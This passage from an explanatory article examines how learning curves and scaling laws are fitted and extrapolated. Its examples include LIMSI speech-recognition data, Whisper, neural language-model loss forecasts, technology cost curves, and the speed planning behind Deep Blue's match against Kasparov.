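The range of data fitted also matters. The 2002 results for training on human transcripts were 53.1 per cent with 0.2 hours of speech, 33.3 with one hour, 20.7 with 33, 19.1 with 67 and 18.0 with 123. A line through the 33-hour and 123-hour points reaches zero at about 790,000 hours, close to Moore's upper figure for that year, while a line through the one-hour and 123-hour points reaches zero at 35,000. The two estimates would be similar if the data fitted a straight line well.

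In a 2013 talk recorded by SuperLectures, Lamel showed a curve of the laboratory's supervised results from about 2000 and said it started to level off at 50 to 100 hours, after which nobody would want to spend much on more data. Moore had called the same kind of result nearly linear. Both descriptions are fair, because Moore was counting doublings and Lamel was thinking of the cost of the next hundred hours. Going from 123 hours to 246 would have improved the result by perhaps 1.2 points and taken 2,500 to 5,000 hours of transcribers' work.

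A method can also improve if its whole curve moves down without a change in slope. With 123 hours of human transcripts, Lamel and colleagues cut the error from 18.0 to 17.1 per cent by using separate sound models for men and women and for telephone and studio recordings. They then cut it to 15.6 per cent with about five times the computing time. At 1.39 points per doubling, the two steps together gave the same improvement as 3.3 times the data. Viering and Loog describe a large study of neural networks, by Hestness and others, in which the design of the network mostly determined the constant a, while the exponent b depended on the subject matter. On that evidence, new methods usually shift a curve without changing its slope, although the comparison of LSTMs with Transformers found a difference in slope as well. Speech error rates later fell a long way, with both new methods and far more data.

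### Why learning curves have these shapes

A good reason to expect a particular formula would be stronger evidence for it than a close fit to five points. Theory helps somewhat, mainly by explaining where power laws and floors can come from.

Many tasks contain a few common cases and a very long list of rare ones. Marcus Hutter has analysed a simple learner for such tasks, and Viering and Loog single out his work for explaining how a wide variety of exponents can arise. Suppose a machine gets a word right only if the word appeared in its training data, and the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to 1/k². After n words of training, the machine has probably seen the words with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the first √n words on the list. The remaining words have a combined frequency proportional to 1/√n, so the error follows a power law with an exponent of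 0.5.

If the frequencies fall off more slowly, as 1/k^1.1, the same reasoning gives an exponent of 0.09. More of the error then comes from very rare words, and each doubling of the data removes only about 6 per cent of the error. Real recognisers are much more complicated, but the example shows that the distribution of word frequencies alone can make the error fall steadily and very slowly.

Hestness and others found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, so a doubling of data removed between 5 and 22 per cent of the error. Researchers are also trying to predict exponents without fitting them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the exponent for a language model's training data from two measured statistics of the text, then compares the prediction with the curves of trained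 models.

Floors have at least two sources, and a small example separates them. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a point at position p belongs to class A with probability p and otherwise to class B. The learner gives each new point the class of the nearest training example. With n examples its expected error is

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

which is 50 per cent with one example, 34.4 per cent with ten, and never less than 33.3. The classes are partly random, so nobody could avoid all errors. But a rule that always picked the likelier class would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time. Of this method's floor, 25 points therefore belong to the task and the other 8.3 belong to the method, and more data removes neither. A fitted c cannot show how much of it a better method would remove.

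If the filtered curve for the LIMSI data had a floor, part of it could also have come from mistakes in the machine's own transcripts or from the recogniser's limited computing time, and only the rest from speech that nobody can make out.

In theory, error can follow curves other than a power law. When the classes in a problem like this one are well separated, the nearest-example method's error falls exponentially, halving with each additional example. One study of decision trees on 121 datasets found that at least one standard formula fitted well in 86 cases. An exponential with a floor fitted best in 64 of these, and a power law with a floor in 13. Viering and Loog conclude that no universal formula exists. They consider the power law a good candidate for large neural networks but note that many studies reporting one tried no other formula.

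### Checking returns and misses

A developer can look for a floor without fitting anything, by working out the return per doubling over successive ranges. A constant number of points per doubling points to a log-linear curve, a constant share of the error to a power law, and a falling share to a floor. Lamel and colleagues also published a sixth filtered result that Moore did not use, 19.4 per cent with 188 hours, which gives one more range:

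| Hours of speech | Doublings | Points removed per doubling | Share of error removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 13 | 1.12 | 1.8 | 7.0% |
| 13 to 21 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 7.2% |
| 21 to 57 | 1.44 | 1.0 | 4.4% |
| 57 to 108 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 6.2% |
| 108 to 188 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 3.1% |

The returns fall on both counts, but unevenly, and much of the unevenness could be noise. If the 57-hour system had scored 20.8 instead of 21.1, the returns on either side of it would be 1.2 and 1.0 points and the decline would look smooth. Short ranges amplify the noise because the return is then a small difference divided by a small number. With a standard error of 0.2 points in each measurement, the final return of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.35.

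Even a clear fall in the return may reflect a shortage of some other input. In the Whisper experiments, OpenAI trained models of one medium size on samples of the full dataset. Average error on multilingual speech recognition fell from 92.4 per cent with 3,405 hours to 72.7, 56.6, 45.0 and 36.4 per cent as the data doubled four times. Each doubling removed between 19 and 22 per cent of the error, closely fitting a power law. Extending that power law to the full 681,070 hours gives an error of about 16 per cent, but the measured error was 29.2 per cent. After the first four doublings, each further doubling removed only 6 per cent of the error on average.

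*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* suggests that either the models were too small or trained too briefly for so much data, or the benefit of more data was running out. Larger models kept improving at recognising many languages, which points towards the first explanation, but the paper does not settle the question. If model size was the problem, the flattening was a limit of medium-sized models rather than a floor for the method.

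A flat stretch can also come before an improvement. Viering and Loog built a case in which each example has 99 random numbers and one number that contains the answer very faintly. Their learner's error changes abruptly at about 100 examples. Some learners' error even rises for a while as data increases. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for many methods and datasets, measures each curve at more closely spaced sizes than its predecessor did, and so finds more of these irregularities. A developer with five widely spaced points could miss them.

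The residuals, which are the measured errors minus the fitted errors, can be used to check the fit against all the points at once. If the formula has the right shape, they should scatter randomly above and below zero. For the least-squares line through all six filtered results, the residuals are +0.5, −0.1, −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.4. The data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so the real curve is probably flattening.

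The same pattern appears, a little more weakly, around the best power law without a floor. Residuals can show that a curve bends more than the formula allows, but not whether it will level off at a floor. With six points, a pattern this simple can easily arise by chance. A single faulty measurement at one end can also create it, because end points strongly affect the slope of a least-squares line.

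### Putting an interval on the floor

The most direct test is to estimate c along with a and b. This means trying a series of floors, finding the best a and b for each, and ruling out every floor whose fit is significantly worse than the best one. For the five filtered results up to 108 hours, this gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for c from zero to almost 19.9 per cent. That interval covers nearly every possible floor, since a floor cannot be below zero or above an error that the system has already reached.

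Adding the 188-hour result narrows the interval to about 3 to 18 per cent. This barely excludes a power law with no floor and more firmly excludes the straight line. Forecasts for 680,000 hours still range from about 10 to 18 per cent.

The interval is wide because the floor and the exponent can stand in for each other. In this table, each row fixes b, finds the best a and c for all six results, and gives the root-mean-square miss:

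| Exponent b | Best floor c (%) | Typical miss (points) | Forecast at 680,000 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.23 | 10.6 |
| 0.3 | 15.9 | 0.11 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 | 0.23 | 18.3 |

A curve that approaches a low floor slowly and one that approaches a high floor quickly produce nearly the same errors over the measured range. For this reason, *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) treats the floor and the shape of the curve as a single quantity, and concludes that a "fitted irreducible error" does not measure the real one. If theory could reliably predict the exponent b, fixing b at that value would leave only a narrow range for the floor c.

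Large language models have the same problem, and they cost much more. Their developers often fit a formula with five constants, one for a floor and two each for power laws in model size and amount of training text. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of results, fitted them by the standard procedure, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

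Part of that spread came from the standard procedure, which tries many starting points and keeps the best result, with no measure of how close it is to the best possible fit. In the four sets, its fits were between 2 and 180 per cent worse than the optimum. A better search doesn't remove the spread. In an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both within 1 per cent of the optimum, that differed 75-fold in the compute required.

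A narrow interval can also mislead, because it depends on the formula being right. The interval of 3 to 18 per cent covers only power laws with floors. It also depends on the errors in the six measurements being independent and about equally large, although all six came from one laboratory's recogniser and one test.

Early data rarely determine the floor because most of the early error lies above it. With a floor at 15 per cent, the filtered error was 10.7 points above the floor at 6 hours and still 4.9 points above it at 108. On that curve, the system would need about 39,000 hours to get within one point of the floor and 500,000 to get within half a point. Changes in a and b can make up for a change in c until the part of the error above the floor has become small, and by then the developer has already paid for most of the progress towards the floor.

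### Larger runs and repeated runs

Another measurement in the middle of the range would barely help to distinguish the three curves, but one at a larger input can help a lot. At 188 hours, the curves fitted through the first and last of the original five points predict 18.8, 18.9 and 19.2 per cent. The measured 19.4 per cent is closest to the curve with a floor, but above all three. At 1,000 hours the predictions would be 15.4, 16.3 and 17.7 per cent, and the same test could probably have detected those differences. The best input for the next run is therefore the smallest one at which the curves differ by clearly more than the measurement error.

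Developers can run this check on data they already have by fitting the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) did so for models that match images with text. Formulas with a floor predicted the larger runs better than formulas without one, and the intervals narrowed as the fit included more points. For one model, the predicted accuracy was 77.7 per cent, with an interval from 77.1 to 78.3, and the measured accuracy was 78.4. These results do not show how often such predictions succeed further beyond the fitted runs.

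A larger run often differs from the smaller ones in more than size. The developer may have used up the cleanest data, tried fewer settings because each attempt was so expensive, or kept the model too small, as may have happened with Whisper. Each of these raises the error at the last point and can make a curve without a floor look as if it has one.

Repeated runs show how much the results vary by luck. Ideally, a developer trains the system several times on different random selections of each amount of data, and also varies the test. The LIMSI test had two halves, recorded a few months apart. With 123 hours of human transcripts, the recogniser got 19.3 per cent of the words wrong in one half and 17.1 per cent in the other, a larger difference than several of the gains in the filtered series. Comparing systems on the same recordings removes much of this variation. From 1 hour to 123, the error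 fell by 15.9 points on one half and 14.8 on the other, a difference of 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 between the error rates at 123 hours.

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but can also change the curve's shape. Psychologists have long debated whether the smooth power laws in averaged human learning data come from averaging people who each improve exponentially, at different rates. Viering and Loog raise the same concern about machines. The average over many languages or test sets can follow a power law that no individual curve follows, so the individual curves are worth plotting too.

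Repetition also can't correct a mistake that every run shares. Before training a neural network, developers choose settings such as how strongly each example changes it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings they saw no regular curve, and with 16 they couldn't fit one reliably. With 64 the curve was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

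Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A developer who tries the same few settings at every size will therefore tend to leave small models further from their best than large ones. The resulting curve is too steep, and extending it makes the target look easier to reach than it is.

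## Testing an extrapolation before relying on it

A curve that is too steep can still pass very close to every result used to fit it. A developer can test whether the curve also predicts new results by hiding the results at the largest inputs, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. Statisticians call this a hold-out test. Repeating it with different amounts of data hidden shows how the error grows as the curve extends further beyond the data it was fitted to.

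### A test on six results

The LIMSI speech results from the previous section are enough for a small test. Suppose a developer had only the error rates for 6, 13 and 21 hours of filtered speech. A power law without a floor passes within 0.02 points of all three, which looks like an excellent fit. The first row of the table gives this power law's predictions for larger amounts of speech. The other rows give the predictions after adding the 57-hour result and then the 108-hour result.

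| Largest amount in the fit | Prediction for 57 hours (measured 21.1%) | For 108 hours (measured 19.9%) | For 188 hours (measured 19.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hours | 20.2 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| 57 hours | – | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| 108 hours | – | – | 18.9 |

The curve misses by 0.1 and 0.5 points when extended to less than twice the data, by 0.9 and 0.6 at about three times, by 1.0 at five times and by 1.6 at nine times. All six predictions are too low. They share measurements, so they are not independent tests, but missing in the same direction each time suggests that the formula has the wrong shape. Allowing for a floor would not have improved the first forecast, because the first three results happen to steepen slightly and the best-fitting floor for them is zero.

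OpenAI's multilingual speech results fail the same test by a much wider margin. A power law fitted to the five smallest samples predicted little more than half the error measured on the full dataset.

### Choosing what to hide

Hiding random results, or results from the middle of the range, mainly tests whether the curve can fill a gap between known points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to language models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and hides each size in turn. It treats the error at the largest size as a lower bound on the error of its forecasts for models of 1 and 2 billion parameters. The formula also did well on two extra models of 32 and 410 million parameters, but those sizes lie inside the fitted range, so these results support the forecasts less.

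The range of results hidden from the fit should be about as long as the range of the real forecast. A developer who wants to forecast ten times beyond the data needs to hide the top tenfold of the range, even if that leaves few results to fit. After the test, the developer can refit the curve to all the results for the actual forecast.

A researcher who tries several formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden results needs a second hidden set to test it, because the choice depended on the first. In 2026 experiments with small language models, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation, and reserved models of 268 million for the final test.

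*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce a single forecast curve, with no range around it. A developer can estimate a range from the errors of past forecasts. A developer with LIMSI's first five results could have tested forecasts against them and found that the forecasts were too low by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 points. A forecast for 188 hours with a margin of about a point, mostly above the predicted value, would have included the measured result.

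### Formulas compared by their predictions

A company that needs a translation system for its own documents may have to pay people to translate training text, and would like to know in advance how much to buy. Kolachina, Cancedda and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction of Learning Curves in Machine Translation*, studied this problem for statistical translation, the approach that came before neural networks. They trained systems on 30 combinations of languages and subject matter, each with 14 amounts of text, and tested them on several test sets to get 96 curves. They then compared six formulas, all of them with a ceiling. The table gives average errors in BLEU points for four of these:

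| Formula | Constants | Error over the fitted curve | Error at the next size | Error at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 6.94 |
| Stretched exponential | 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Power law | 3 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Shifted power law | 4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1.02 |

The shifted power law fits best but predicts less accurately than two of the others. The plain exponential looks tolerable except when predicting the largest size, where it is off by almost 7 points. Kolachina and colleagues chose the three-constant power law as the best compromise.

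That formula predicted scores from systems trained on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 sentence pairs, with a typical error of 1.7 points at 75,000 pairs and 4.2 at 500,000. Adding information about the text, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the difference in word order between the languages, reduced these errors to about 1.5 and 3.8. With that information alone and no translated training text, the error at 75,000 pairs was 6 points, compared with 12 from assuming the average of the other curves.

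The curves extrapolated from results at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pairs missed by 1.5 points at 75,000 pairs and 3.4 at 500,000. Adding a result at 1,000 pairs roughly halved both errors, to 0.8 and 1.9. This required no extra translation because the developer could take the 1,000 pairs from the 20,000.

These figures may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the "true" scores came from power laws fitted to each complete set of measurements and so had the same shape as the forecasts. Even so, the extrapolated curves tended to overestimate scores for large amounts of text.

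Later studies of neural networks were broader but often reported only how well a curve fitted. The best known, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), describes work by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech on amounts of data that roughly doubled each time, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. Performance on all four tasks followed power laws once the networks had enough data to do better than guessing, which in image recognition took about 25 pictures of each kind of object.

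When the language models' error at the largest sizes rose above the power law, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings, searched for better ones, and usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the power law hard to refute. A developer who keeps adjusting only the largest runs until they match the power law could take a long time to recognise a real floor in the error.

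Their speech results also show why a test should increase everything the developer plans to increase. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. A network with 87 million stayed near the trend for longer. Testing only the smallest network would have suggested a limit that larger networks passed.

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argued that researchers should judge a curve by its predictions instead of its fit. In its main example, the paper fitted power laws with floors to the error of an image-recognition network that had seen up to 500 million training images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave curves that almost overlapped. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, so each doubling of the number of images removed 15 per cent of the error above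 the floor. But the curve that best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion images had an exponent of 0.40, or 24 per cent per doubling.

They also fitted power laws to the results of five translation models for up to 256 million sentence pairs, then used the fits to predict the loss at 512 million. Predictions from power laws without a floor were off by roughly 17 to 26 per cent, and those from power laws with one by 1 to 6 per cent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise finds that leaving out the floor can more than halve the estimated exponent.

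Their own formula added an initial flat stretch, where the network performs at chance, and gave the best predictions on more than 70 per cent of 72 image tasks. Most of these tests extended the curve only to twice the input used to fit it, so they are good evidence about which formula to prefer for the next doubling but much weaker evidence about which to prefer for the next ten doublings.

### Curves that change slope

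All the formulas so far have a single exponent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allowed the exponent to change. With one change of slope, or "break", and with c as the floor, their formula is

e = c + a × x^(−b) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

When x is well below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is b. When x is well above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−g), so the exponent becomes b + g. The constant f sets how sharp the change is. Each additional break adds another bracket. A negative g can make the error rise for a while.

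On the same tests, this formula predicted best in 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. The formula that had predicted best in most of the image tasks in the earlier comparison now did so in only 10. More constants can also make predictions worse. On one image task the broken power law missed by about 20 per cent, while the simplest power law missed by about 14. Caballero and colleagues therefore suggest holding back the last few results available for fitting and using them to choose the number of breaks.

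The formula can fit a break that already appears in the results, but it can't predict one from results well before it. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. At about 415 training examples, the error began to fall much faster. They averaged more than a thousand runs at each data size, yet could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included results up to at least 720 examples. To test whether noise was the cause, they generated noise-free results from the fitted formula. They still needed results up to 415 examples, very close to the break.

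A hold-out test also can't detect a sharp change that lies beyond the largest result. The hidden results all fall below the change, so the curve can predict them well and still miss it.

### Forecasts of loss

The longest successful extrapolations are of neural network loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller language models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate.

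In the physics paper *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data to 136 results before training five larger models to test it. This is a stricter test than holding out existing results, because nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit results that did not yet exist.

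| Compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

Every prediction is within 1 per cent, and the errors do not grow with distance. But the loss fell by only 3.5 per cent from the first of these models to the last, so a forecast of no change would have missed the last model's loss by less than 4 per cent. The formula predicted 87 per cent of the improvement across the five models, which is still very good, though less impressive than "within 1 per cent" suggests. Because the curve is so flat, an error of 1 per cent in the loss also means an error of nearly 20 per cent in the estimate of the data needed to reach a given loss.

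Other tests went less well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a formula to language models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger, which were left out of the fit. The typical error was about 8 per cent on the larger models and 5 per cent on those in the fit. The runs left out of the fit also repeated the training text many more times, which may account for part of the difference. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) reports an average error of 5.9 per cent on members of Pythia, a public family of language models, that were left out of its fit. The error was 10.2 per cent on a version of the family trained on text without duplicates.

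*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) suggests that poor estimates of the floor are the likely cause when its curves fail at more than 20 times the compute used to fit them. In the LIMSI example, too, small errors in the shape of the curve mattered more the further it extended.

### Forecasts of task performance

Developers usually want something other than a low loss from a model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out early that a model's general loss improves smoothly with scale, but its specific behaviours can be much harder to predict.

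Part of the difference arises because the success rates of individual steps multiply. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 70 per cent per step it succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts, at 90 per cent in 35 and at 95 per cent in 60. The skill at each step may improve smoothly, but a developer who scores only finished tasks will see almost no successes until late in the process, and so will have no early trend to extrapolate.

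A common method is to forecast the loss first and then convert it to a task score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual conversion: that the average loss is enough to predict the score, and that the score rises along an S-shaped curve from chance to a maximum as the loss falls. An accurate loss forecast doesn't help much if either assumption is wrong.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The trend also depended on the setup. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer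 choices.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as showing that only a minority of task curves extrapolate reliably. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the 2025 study sorted curves by shape and did not measure errors on hidden results. Its figure of 39 per cent is therefore not the success rate of forecasts. A smooth curve may still bend later, and a formula that includes a break may predict an irregular curve.

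Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 models from six families by loss on ordinary web text and by score on six difficult reasoning tests. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would mean complete agreement. As an alternative to web-text loss, they showed each model a worked solution and measured how well it predicted each next piece. Combining several such measures raised the correlation to 0.81. Similar measures, taken early in a training run, predicted accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

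Within one family of models, loss can be a much better guide. Uslu and colleagues found that jet networks with lower loss also did better on two standard physics tasks after further training. Lourie and colleagues tested small language models of two designs in 2026 and found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several easy tasks, regardless of design. Both groups kept the training data the same, whereas Patel's 18 models came from different developers and had different training. A developer who changes the training data therefore has to retest the link between loss and task performance, even if the forecast of loss has passed every test.

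### S-curves and cost curves

Forecasters of technology had met the same problems long before neural networks. They often describe growth with an S-curve, such as

S = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t is time, k is the speed of growth and t₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling. Early on, this curve is almost identical to exponential growth with no ceiling at all. When S has reached 10 per cent of M, the matching exponential is only 11 per cent higher. At 20 per cent of M it is 25 per cent higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. If each measurement is uncertain by 10 per cent, the first few tell a forecaster very little about M.

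Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the effect in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one nine times out of ten. So even when simulated growth follows an S-curve, a forecaster has to wait for about half of it to estimate its ceiling moderately well.

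Costs allow a different kind of test, because many technologies have long price records. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond went back through the records of 53 technologies, made forecasts from each past date using only the data available by then, and compared them with what followed. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes by a steady average amount each year plus a random amount with standard deviation K. If a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is

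K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future random changes, which accumulate over time. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With ten years of data and a K of 0.10, the typical error is about 11 per cent after one year. It grows to a factor of 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlation between successive years' changes, which widens the errors further.

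Because the same pattern described many technologies, a forecaster with a short record for one technology can use the error sizes from others. AI developers could similarly pool their hold-out tests, measuring how far each one extrapolates in doublings of input instead of years. But a cost curve plotted against years, like the chess record, also includes the effect of any growth in investment and research.

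### How far a passed test reaches

If a curve has predicted hidden results at ten times the input, it is reasonable to rely on it for roughly another factor of ten, and to expect an error at least as large, provided that the method, data and tuning stay much the same. A successful test is only weak evidence about the floor. Before Uslu and colleagues trained their large models, curves with floors from zero to about 0.2 fitted the smaller models' results almost equally well. Their forecast assumed a floor near zero and succeeded, but they did not conclude that the real floor was zero, because some jets are impossible to classify with certainty.

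A rough calculation shows why they were right to be careful. Two loss curves can have the same value and slope in the middle of their data even if one has no floor and the other has a floor of 0.2. At the amount of data their large models used, these curves differ by less than 1 per cent. Yet reaching a target loss of 0.15 would take an enormous amount of data on the curve with no floor and would be impossible on the other.

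The choice of floor can even change which of two methods looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a language model. They fitted curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters, once with a separate floor for each design and once with a shared floor, and tested the curves on models of 134 million. Both versions predicted the held-out results about equally well. But at larger scales, the curves with separate floors predicted that the older design would eventually win, while those with a shared floor predicted that the newer one would stay ahead.

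## Working out what the rest of the way would cost: chess and Go

If a curve has passed its tests, a developer can use it to estimate the cost of the gap. On a log-linear curve this takes one division. Let G be the gap and r the return on a tenfold increase in the input. Then

n = G / r

is the number of tenfold increases that would close the gap, and the developer needs 10ⁿ times the present input. If the available input grows by a fraction g each year, getting there takes n / log₁₀(1 + g) years.

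Because n is an exponent, a small error in r matters more when the gap is large. If the true r is 10 per cent lower than the estimate, reaching the goal takes 1.7 times the expected resources when the estimated n was 2, and 13 times when it was 10.

### From Deep Thought to Kasparov

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. IBM then hired three of them to build Deep Blue, which was meant to beat Garry Kasparov. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) explains how the team estimated the speed Deep Blue would need.

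Kasparov's rating was about 350 points above Deep Thought's. The machine's designers thought he could gain another 200 points from having studied its games, so they took the gap to be 550. Each extra ply of search had added about 200 points to earlier machines and needed about six times the speed. At that rate, closing the gap would take 2.75 plies, which they rounded up to 3. Three extra plies need 6³, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to examine at least 150 million.

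To compare this with other inputs, it helps to convert the return per ply into a return per tenfold increase:

r = 200 / log₁₀(6) = 200 / 0.778 = 257 Elo points

This is close to the 242 points in the historical regression, though that figure also includes the effect of better software. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, 286 times as many as Deep Thought. That is 2.46 tenfold increases, worth about 630 points at 257 points each, which is 80 more than the gap. Someone who mistook the 200 points per ply for the return on a tenfold increase would get about 490 and conclude that Deep Blue was too slow.

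The paper contains a similar mistake, because it also describes the return as close to 100 points per doubling of speed. A sixfold increase is 2.58 doublings, so 200 points per ply is only 77 points per doubling. The table shows how much the answer depends on such details. In the last row, the first extra ply is still worth 200 points, but each doubling gains 10 per cent less than the one before.

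| Gap (Elo) | Return | Speed needed (positions a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 200 per ply | 16 million |
| 550 | 200 per ply | 97 million |
| 550 | 100 per doubling | 32 million |
| 550 | 200 for the first ply, then falling | 780 million |

### How much margin was there?

With the falling return in the last row, Deep Blue's speed would have added about 480 points instead of 630, turning the margin of 80 points into a shortfall of 70. Even a steady return had to stay above 224 points per tenfold increase in speed to avoid a shortfall, and that is only 13 per cent below the planning figure. Fritz 6 later gained a total of 297 points from its tenth, eleventh and twelfth plies, about half of what the plan assumed for three plies.

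In a newsgroup discussion around the time of the matches, the programmer John Stanback made a forecast that assumed the same kind of decline. He started from a program rated 2200 at 1,000 positions a second, and assumed that the first doubling in speed would add 70 points and each later one about 10 per cent less than the one before. This gave a rating of 2763 at 64 million positions a second. He judged that speed roughly equivalent to Deep Blue's search and thought it "could be tough to beat Kasparov". With a steady 70 points per doubling, the same program would have reached 3320. Stanback's curve has a ceiling at 2900 and doesn't reach 2815, roughly Kasparov's rating, until about a billion positions a second.

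The Deep Blue team had reasons to expect better. Belle's gains had seemed to taper off beyond eight plies, but Hitech and Deep Thought, which were faster, both played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. The team also built an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, which examined 3 to 5 million positions a second. At 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, it should have gained 160 to 220 points on Deep Thought. Deep Thought had been about 350 points behind Kasparov and Deep Thought 2 was about 200 behind, so the gain was roughly 150 points, partly due to better chess knowledge. That was slightly disappointing but close enough to justify going on. Two more plies would cover the remaining 200 points and the 200 allowed for Kasparov's preparation. This required 36 times the speed of Deep Thought 2, or 110 to 180 million positions a second, which was close to the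 earlier estimate.

The 1995 design also left a margin over the 550-point gap. It allowed for 1,024 chess chips and about a billion positions a second, which would be worth 810 points if the return stayed steady. The machine that played in 1997 had 480 chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second in that match on searches longer than a minute. By the planning formula, that speed was worth 580 points, 30 more than the gap.

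Each extra chip also added less speed, because many chips sat idle or searched lines that a single chip would have skipped. With 24 chips, the machine searched about 7 times as fast as with one chip in sharp positions and 18 times as fast in quiet ones. For all 480 chips, Campbell and colleagues had only indirect evidence, which suggested an efficiency of 8 to 12 per cent, or the work of about 38 to 58 chips. By that estimate, twenty times as many chips gave only three to five times the speed. A developer who assumes that twice the money buys twice as many positions per second will therefore underestimate the cost of closing a gap in search speed.

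### Forecasts of a computer champion

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 by 4–2 and won the second in May 1997 by 3½–2½. People had been forecasting for forty years when a computer would beat the world champion.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1957 | before 1967 | 30 years early |
| David Levy, from a graph of ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
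| Average of a survey | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, in the survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, in the survey | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| David Levy, in the survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, again | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

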